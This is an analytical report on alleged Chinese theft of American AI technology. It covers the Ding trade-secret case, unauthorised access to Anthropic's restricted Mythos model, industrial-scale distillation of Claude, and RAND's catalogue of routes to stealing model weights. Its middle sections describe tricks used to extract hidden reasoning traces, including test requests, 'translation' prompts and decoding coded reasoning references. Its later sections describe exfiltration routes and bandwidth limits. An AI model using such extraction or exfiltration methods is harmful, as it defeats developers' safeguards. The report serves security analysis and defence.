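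For those counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding meant or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state, but not that the state had asked for the files. Before the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the counts required a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, but Chhabria rejected that argument, Courthouse News reported.

Nearly all of the prosecutors' evidence about Ding's intentions came from the autumn of 2023. In November he circulated a presentation that quoted Chinese government policies on AI. Zhisuan's list of possible customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company. In early December he applied to a Shanghai government talent programme that rewards people for bringing their expertise to China, and wrote that he would help the country reach an international standard in computing power. An internal memo from the same month listed government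 agencies and universities as future customers.

But Ding had finished uploading the trade secrets that spring. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. This answer was weak because in May 2022 Zhisuan did not exist and Ding was negotiating for a job at Rongshu, a private company.

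Prosecutors also relied on the download in December 2023, when Ding was seeking state customers. Chhabria objected that they had never told the jury the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer agreed, saying prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences" at the trial.

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

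A judge can overturn a verdict in this way only if no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence, so the ruling is a serious defeat for the prosecutors, though quite a narrow one. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes it to prosecutors' failure to prove that Ding was working for China, but the law didn't require them to prove that. If they had presented the December download as a theft, they would at least have had evidence of intent from the right time. They might still have lost, because Chhabria seems to have distinguished between wanting the state as a customer and wanting to benefit it.

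The case proves that Ding, an engineer, stole AI secrets from Google while he was starting a company in China, but not that the Chinese state ordered the theft, knew about it or received anything. China's policies may still have encouraged him, since offering money and customers to returning engineers gives them a reason to bring technology home even if nobody asks them to steal it. But Ding applied to the talent programme more than a year after he began copying files, so it probably wasn't his original motive.

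### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must then serve two years of supervised release, and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, gives the same prison term but a $25,000 fine.

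The maximum was ten years for each theft count. Federal guidelines tie the recommended sentence for theft largely to the victim's financial loss, and Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered none. They asked for three months of home confinement, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Chhabria thought the recommended range of zero to six months was too low for so serious a crime, according to Rosen's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. AMSC had lost a large amount of business because of Sinovel's theft, whereas Google still had its documents and no Chinese competitor had used them. Financial loss is a poor measure of the harm if the main worry is what a foreign country might do with the technology.

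Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) names them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two of its investment funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. Rongshu is not on the list. Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

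The department acted under a 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets. It did not have to prove its case to a jury. Its treatment of MiraclePlus is also somewhat at odds with the trial, where prosecutors presented the firm as among those Ding had deceived. The firm could have benefited from the theft without knowing about it, and the published evidence doesn't show that it knew. None of the five is a government agency, so the sanctions are not further evidence against the Chinese state.

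### Incidents at OpenAI, Mercor and Anthropic

Officials and commentators often mention several other incidents alongside Ding's. They vary widely in what outsiders obtained and how strong the connection to China is.

| Incident | What outsiders obtained | Connection to China | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Documents on chips and data centres | Two private start-ups | Conviction for theft, under appeal |
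| OpenAI, 2023 | Employees' discussions of its technology | None known | Press report |
| Mercor, 2026 | Data used to train AI models | None known | The company's confirmation of a breach |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Use of the model | None known | Press report |
| Claude Mythos, reported in June 2026 | Suspected access to the model | Suspected | Press report |

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

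Outsiders cannot check that belief. The FBI might have recognised the hacker's servers or methods from other cases, but OpenAI did not ask. But nobody has produced evidence that the hacker was Chinese either. People associate the incident with China mainly because Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. He was warning about what could happen and did not identify the hacker.

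Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade examples that several leading AI companies use for training. In spring 2026 it confirmed a breach that began when hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program that many developers use to connect their software to AI models. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have a large amount of Mercor's data.

The training examples a company pays for can show a competitor which skills the company is trying to teach its next model and how it judges a good answer. A thief who breaks into one supplier may learn this about several companies, even if each protects its own network well. There is no public evidence that anyone working for China carried out the breach, though a Chinese company or agency might be able to buy the data from the criminals.

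In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to the model because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job. The group guessed the model's online address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. Bloomberg's source said the Mercor breach had revealed that pattern. If so, data from the breach helped outsiders reach Anthropic's most restricted model within weeks.

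Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the supplier's systems. The members reportedly wanted to try out new models and avoided using Mythos for hacking. They queried the model but did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could end their use by closing the account or changing the address. Neither step would stop someone who had a copy of the weights. The incident has no known connection to China, though a spy could have got in the same way.

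A more serious allegation followed in June, when a government order took two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. Semafor reported that suspected access to Mythos by people linked to China was part of the reason for the order. This is the only one of these incidents at AI companies with a suspected link to the Chinese state, but the evidence is weak because no named official has publicly confirmed the access. The order is not independent evidence of it, since a government can act on a suspicion that later proves wrong.

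Even if the suspicion was correct, someone with that access could have used Mythos to look for software flaws or collected its answers, but could not have kept the model after Anthropic shut them out.

### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. None of the 2026 incidents described above is such a case.

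Weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into the developer's network. Neither leak had a known link to China, but once the files were public, anyone there could download them.

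The lack of a confirmed theft is only moderate evidence that none has happened. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The intruders may also go unnoticed, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did for more than a year on average. A company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did about a lesser intrusion in 2023.

A Chinese company that published a stolen model under its own name would also risk being caught, because the owner could compare the two sets of weights. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the weights of two Chinese models and argued that Huawei had based one of its Pangu models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Huawei denied it. The dispute shows that copying can leave signs in the weights, though people may disagree about what the signs mean. The method requires both sets of weights, so it could not expose an intelligence service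 that ran a stolen model in secret.

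## Have Chinese companies copied American models through their outputs?

A company that can't get a model's weights can still collect the model's answers and train another model on them. American AI companies and officials have accused eight Chinese companies of doing this to American models, often through thousands of fake accounts. There is fairly good evidence that several of them did so, although most of it comes from Anthropic, which competes with them. It is far less clear how much their models depend on the practice.

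### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training raises the probability it gives to each next token in its training text. In distillation, that text comes from another model, called the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, discards the bad ones, such as code that doesn't run, and trains its own model, called the student, on the rest. This training reduces the sum of −log *p* over all the tokens in those answers, where *p* is the probability the student gives each token.

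A developer that distils its own model can train on the model's text and also on the probabilities it assigned to other possible tokens, so each example carries more information. An outsider usually gets only the text, and so needs more examples.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is better training data than the answer alone because a model trained on it can learn the steps. American companies therefore hide the trace or show only a summary, and distillers try to recover it. Anthropic reports that one lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand test requests, each with a different trick for revealing its reasoning, and then used the tricks that worked in a larger campaign. Another lab told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its reasoning so that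 a later request can build on the same trace. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved this reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into readable text.

The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task, and the training rewards high grades. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and the student doesn't have to imitate the teacher's wording.

### What the student gains

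Early experiments suggested that models trained on a stronger model's answers mostly learned to imitate its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought about 70 per cent of these models' answers were as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style, but on tests of factual knowledge and other skills they improved little except on tasks that the training examples covered.

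Reasoning traces seem to work much better. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent, and to 57 per cent when the researchers also made it think for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Presumably the model had already learned most of the mathematics, and training on the traces made it better at applying it.

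DeepSeek published a larger comparison in January 2025. It trained a similar Qwen model on about 800,000 examples produced with its own R1 model, which then scored 73 per cent on the same competition. A second copy of the Qwen model, trained by reinforcement learning without R1's examples, scored 47 per cent. Distillation was cheaper and more effective for a model of that size.

These results make the allegations plausible, since Anthropic says several companies took far more than 800,000 exchanges. They don't show how much Alibaba or Moonshot gained from Claude. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the companies have the data. The gain is probably smaller when a model is already nearly as capable as the one it is trained to imitate. Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the labs collected,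 but it gives no figures.

Distillation also produces only an imperfect copy of the teacher model. The distiller needs a capable base model and the chips to train it, and must collect new outputs to keep up as the teacher improves. The student learns little about subjects the prompts did not cover. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over either, which is plausible if the examples contain few refusals. The company adds that a distilled model can still gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. Stealing the weights would give a thief the whole model at once, including abilities that the developer had blocked customers from using.

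### What Anthropic says it counted

OpenAI has been accusing DeepSeek of distillation since early 2025. Anthropic published the first detailed numbers on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, where it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab of using almost 25,000 more, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that these operators mainly targeted software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks. Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese labs in its September threat report.

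| When Anthropic reported it | Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 | |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million | |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | 13 million | |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
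| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba figures cover periods that overlap by about five weeks, so they can't be added together. Anthropic gave no count for SenseTime, which allegedly bought other people's conversations with Claude, or for MiniMax's later activity.

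An exchange is one request and one reply, and a coding task can take dozens of them. Many exchanges never became training examples. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up traces it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems. Some of the traffic came from the Chinese companies' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some users of its models through coding tools. Both companies saved exchanges for training, but they were also selling Claude's work as their own, which is a different kind of deception from distillation.

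Anthropic is well placed to identify who was querying its models because it could see their accounts, payments and network addresses. It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same operators on their own systems. But Anthropic published none of the account records behind these statements, so outsiders have to rely on its word.

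Anthropic also has reasons to press these accusations. RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that the June letter asked Congress to restrict China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that AI companies could share information about distillers. Anthropic has also argued that Chinese companies' rapid progress comes partly from copying, and so does not show that export controls on chips have failed. On the other hand, the September report admits that the labs repeatedly got past Anthropic's defences, which reflects badly on the company.

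Evidence from other sources is weaker. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT when it came out in December 2024, and in 2025 the developer Sam Paech found that an updated R1 tended to use the same words and phrases as Gemini. Both could be signs of distillation, but they could also come from training on ordinary web pages, which by then contained a lot of text written by AI models.

### The September 2026 advisory

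The American government had already taken up the accusation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*. The most detailed official account is an advisory of 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists American models they allegedly distilled.

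The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and only two of the twelve, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were certainly on sale by then.

| American model on the list | Released | DeepSeek version it could have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
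| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updates to V3 (March 2025) and R1 (May 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Update to R1 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025), or just possibly V3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names that OpenAI used. They probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which came out in April 2025.

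If "V3" means everything up to V3.2, later versions therefore explain much of the list, but not all of it. The agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025", and three of the models came out after the middle of 2025, when the alleged activity was supposed to have ended. Most likely, someone combined evidence from several periods under a single heading. The list can't be right as written, though DeepSeek may well have distilled all twelve models.

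The error weakens one of the agencies' main points. DeepSeek became famous partly because of a reported training cost of $5.6 million, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) called this the sharpest line in the advisory. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and its technical report said plainly that this covered only the final training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that it isn't the full cost, but any distilled data in the original V3 must have come from a model available in 2024, and the only such models on their list are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative.

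The list for Moonshot has oddities too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot didn't need a fake account to use. It also includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for the same model.

The most striking claim about Moonshot is that it used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. A government order kept Fable 5 off the market from 12 June to 30 June, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. Moonshot would have had to collect the data before the order or in the sixteen days between its end and K3's release. That timing is tight but possible, since fine-tuning comes late in training and can be quick. However, Anthropic says in its September report that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of Fable's class, and the only attempt on Fable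 it describes is Zhipu's. The report therefore doesn't support the claim, though the agencies may have had information from elsewhere, or Moonshot may have bought the data from a reseller.

The agencies name models and skills for both companies but don't give the number of accounts or explain how they know. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, notes that the advisory has more detail than earlier American accusations. But that detail is not itself evidence, and much of it may have come from the AI companies. If so, the agencies' signatures add little independent confirmation.

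The agencies also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' work, not just a supplement. Scale alone can't show this. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens, whereas Zhipu says it trained its GLM-5 model on 28.5 trillion, according to Particle News' *Zhipu releases open-source GLM-5 as OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling US models*. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.035% of that. This small share doesn't prove that distillation is only a supplement either, because the s1 experiment showed that a small amount of good data at the end of training can matter far more than its share suggests.

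The phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is a weaker claim than it seems. In the standard intelligence sense, "likely" would mean a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. Chinese officials could also have been aware of the campaigns without directing them, and could have learned of them from the news in February. Some of Anthropic's evidence fits poorly with close state supervision, because a government that was managing these campaigns would hardly have let them send its own files to an American company. Moonshot passed Claude requests that included surveillance-camera records of one person in Chengdu, uploaded by a user whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the PLA. DeepSeek passed on material from engineers building a system for a Chinese police bureau.

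### The replies, and whether this is theft

The day after the advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports but urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the charges "groundless" and a pretext for "industrial monopoly", according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. The ministry also threatened to retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) reported.

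In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, the ministry both denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a Washington research centre. Both claims can be true, because a company can distil its own models or open-weight ones, but neither addresses the fake accounts.

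The companies have said less. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters or to the state-run Global Times when the June letter became public. DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company told reviewers that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That would explain why a model would call itself ChatGPT, but it doesn't address Anthropic's later accusations, which concern requests to Claude.

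*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well. Tian is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic itself says that leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, trained a model called Alpaca on them and published the result.

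American companies have also trained their models on other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was lawful but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Novelists might reasonably wonder why an AI company should have more control over its model's answers than they have over their books. The complaint of double standards is a fair one about how much sympathy the American companies deserve, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic alleges.

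Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and American AI companies' terms generally forbid customers to use answers to build competing models. Distilling through a false account breaks those terms. But breaking a contract isn't theft, and other laws only partly cover distillation. American copyright doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without human authorship. Trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it operates. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current export controls don't cover large-scale distillation.

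American companies still have some legal arguments. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be trade secret theft, even though anyone was free to look up a single quote. The argument would be stronger for hidden reasoning traces, because the developer takes steps to keep them secret and the distiller uses a trick to get them. Using stolen credit cards and access keys is a crime regardless of what is done with the model's answers, though prosecutors would have to show that the AI lab, and not just the reseller it paid, knew about them. "Theft" is therefore a reasonable word for some of what Anthropic describes, though it fits the rest only loosely.

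### Countermeasures and honest users

Chinese labs mostly reach Claude through resellers known as transfer stations, which open accounts in bulk under false identities and spread requests among them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' questions. A single request usually looks innocent, so Anthropic searches for tens of thousands of similar requests across linked accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

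Banning the accounts has a limited effect. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic can now require the owner of a suspicious account to prove their identity. It has also tightened its checks on students, start-ups and security researchers because distillers had been posing as them, so honest members of those groups must also provide more proof before they can use the model.

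Hiding the reasoning makes the stolen text less useful, but it also prevents paying customers from reading the full reasoning behind an answer they may want to check. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts that connect their own software to the model from changing the earlier part of a conversation once Claude has reasoned about it. Distillers used such changes to extract the reasoning, but developers also make them for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or correcting a mistake. Weaknesses remain elsewhere. In October the security firm Xint reported that its researchers had used a flaw in how OpenAI's system condenses long conversations to move reasoning traces from one model to another (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

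The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is less useful for training. This is the riskiest measure for honest users. They can complain if their accounts are closed, but they won't know that their answers have been altered and may use slightly worse code as a result. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are distilling, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the honest accounts. It would flag 950 distillers and 990 honest customers, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be honest. This problem arises whenever distillers are a small minority.

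Altered answers could also reach people who have never opened an account with an American company. If Moonshot passes a customer's question to Claude and gets back a deliberately weakened reply, the customer receives it under Kimi's name. Researchers have tested a related method, antidistillation sampling, which changes the word choices of the model being copied to make its reasoning traces less useful for training. They found that stronger protection made that model less accurate. Anthropic says it wants safeguards that don't make Claude worse for legitimate customers, but it hasn't published how often its detectors wrongly flag them.

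Better defences may also send distillers to a competitor. Zhipu's staff gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought were less well protected. This is a good argument for sharing information between companies, which the White House has said it wants to make easier. Lawfare doubted that the White House plan would deter Chinese labs much.

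Martindale (2026) observes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that purchased conversations are even harder to stop. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps that people were using to talk to Claude. Anthropic also says that MiniMax secretly set up its own reseller, probably to collect users' exchanges, and that it offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The questions in these transcripts come from real users, so they don't show the repetition that detectors look for, and Claude has already answered them by the time a lab buys the transcripts.

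## How could model weights be stolen?

Distillation gives a company an imperfect imitation of a model. To get the model itself, a thief has to reach a machine that holds the weights and copy a very large file from it. No confirmed case of this is public, so estimates of the risk come mostly from thefts of other things. The fullest study is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists, 14 of them staff of leading AI companies, and looked for real cases in which each method of theft had worked.

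### Where the weights are

During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips, which keep adjusting them. The developer regularly saves copies, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. When training ends, researchers load the weights to study the model or train it further. Once the model is on sale, many servers hold copies, often in a cloud company's data centres, and some customers may run a copy on their own premises.

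Researchers often have the freest access to a model's weights, because much of the software they use to examine the model reads all of them. Engineers can log in to the servers to repair them. RAND heard that a few people in operations or legal departments may have emergency access to every encryption key, and that some of these departments know little about computer security. Ordinary customers can only send questions and read the answers. Software from outside the company also handles the weights, and RAND thought popular machine-learning programs would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other code.

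Encryption protects a file on a disk, but chips normally have to decrypt the weights before they can calculate with them, so an intruder who controls a running server may be able to read the decrypted weights. A researcher may also copy the weights to a second server for a week's work and never delete them, leaving a copy that the security team doesn't know about and so can't protect.

The specialists disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impossible.

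### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation, not by nationality. Each of its security levels describes roughly what a developer needs to withstand one class of attacker, and includes everything in the levels below.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
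|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Access limits, logs, two-step login |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, stronger encryption, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff; two independent layers of defence |
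| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus a state's infrastructure | Separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | An isolated network or purpose-built sealed devices; eight layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels therefore rest on informed guesses about attacks that hardly anyone has seen.

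Not every state-linked attack would take SL4 or SL5 security to stop. The contractor i-Soon relied on crude methods, so much of its work probably belongs in RAND's second or third class of operation. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth. The strength of a Chinese attempt to steal an American model would depend on how much Beijing wants that model compared with its other targets.

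Staffing and budget may also be becoming less reliable measures of attackers' skill. RAND reported market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day and assumed that only capable states have a large supply. But if most of the possible zero-days that two undergraduates and their associates found with Claude were real, a small group can now have such a supply.

### Which routes Chinese hackers have used

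RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. The last column of the table lists similar cases that officials or companies have linked to China, none of which involved model weights.

| Family | Number of routes | What it includes | Similar case linked to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Known software flaws, zero-days | The Exchange break-ins of 2021 |
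| Using real credentials | 4 | Deceptive messages, guessed or exposed passwords | The contractor's password used at the Office of Personnel Management |
| Undermining the login system | 4 | Broken encryption, hidden backdoors, stolen master keys | Storm-0558's forged passes to Microsoft email |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Wrong settings, forgotten copies, weaker ways in | BRICKSTORM intruders reading a copied server while its security software was off |
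| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in AI software, extraction through queries, distillation | Distillation only |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, isolated networks, signals that equipment gives off | Salt Typhoon's copying of telephone traffic |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, break-ins, military seizure | Malware allegedly installed from a USB stick at a French company's Suzhou office |
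| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment, code or service providers | The Treasury breach through BeyondTrust |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a spy as a job applicant | Yanjun Xu's approach to a GE engineer |

The BRICKSTORM intrusions, in which hackers downloaded whole collections of source code, are the closest precedent for the theft of model weights. An intruder who can do that can already do much of what stealing weights requires. But a theft of weights might be easier to notice, because programmers download source code every day, while few people have an ordinary reason to send a full set of weights out of the company.

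Other routes have little or no public precedent. Researchers have recovered one part of several OpenAI models by sending them ordinary queries, but nobody has publicly recovered a whole leading model that way. RAND's specialists disagreed about whether doing so would be very easy or obviously impossible. None of the published cases against China seems to involve an armed raid on a data centre. RAND's example of a military seizure is Myanmar, where soldiers broke into data centres during the 2021 coup.

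Spies can also pick up a computer's sounds, radio waves or changes in power use. Many of the specialists thought this method far too slow to copy a full set of weights, but an encryption key is much smaller, and researchers have extracted one from outside a room with about $3,000 of equipment. Isolated networks are not perfectly safe either. The security firm ESET has counted 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach such networks over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. One specialist told RAND that automated tests on classified networks, which should have no link to the internet, find about 300 unintended connections a year.

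A lack of public cases is weak reassurance, since several national security specialists told RAND that most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND therefore also asked the specialists how likely each route was to work against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. They gave both standard state operations and criminal groups a 60 to 80 per cent chance of bribing or persuading an employee. They gave a standard state operation a 40 to 60 per cent chance of getting a spy hired, and criminal groups less than 20 per cent. These figures are rough averages of opinion, and a route counts as working if it achieves a useful step towards the weights, even if the theft is not completed.

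RAND thought eight of the routes were probably beyond everyone except states, though one of its summary charts gives the number as "about a dozen". So in most cases a state would not need an exotic method. A company that isolates its network but leaves a spare copy of the weights on a research server is protected against the rarer attacks but still exposed to simpler ones.

### Why size is a defence

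Model weights are harder to steal unnoticed than a password because they are much larger. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up about one terabyte. Copying it out of the network at one megabyte per second would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Many models still work well with 4 bits per weight, so a thief could halve both the size and the time by converting the weights before copying them.

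| Outgoing speed | One terabyte (8 bits per weight) | Half a terabyte (4 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 58 days |
| 1.6 kilobytes a second | 20 years | 10 years |

A large data centre's connection can easily carry a gigabyte a second, so the weights' size protects them only if the developer limits or monitors outgoing data. The slowest speed in the table matches a cap RAND suggests for SL4, in which hardware limits outgoing data to about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. A looser cap may not stop a patient intruder. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for 393 days on average, and to keep someone from copying a terabyte in that time, a developer would have to hold the outgoing speed below about 29 kilobytes a second.

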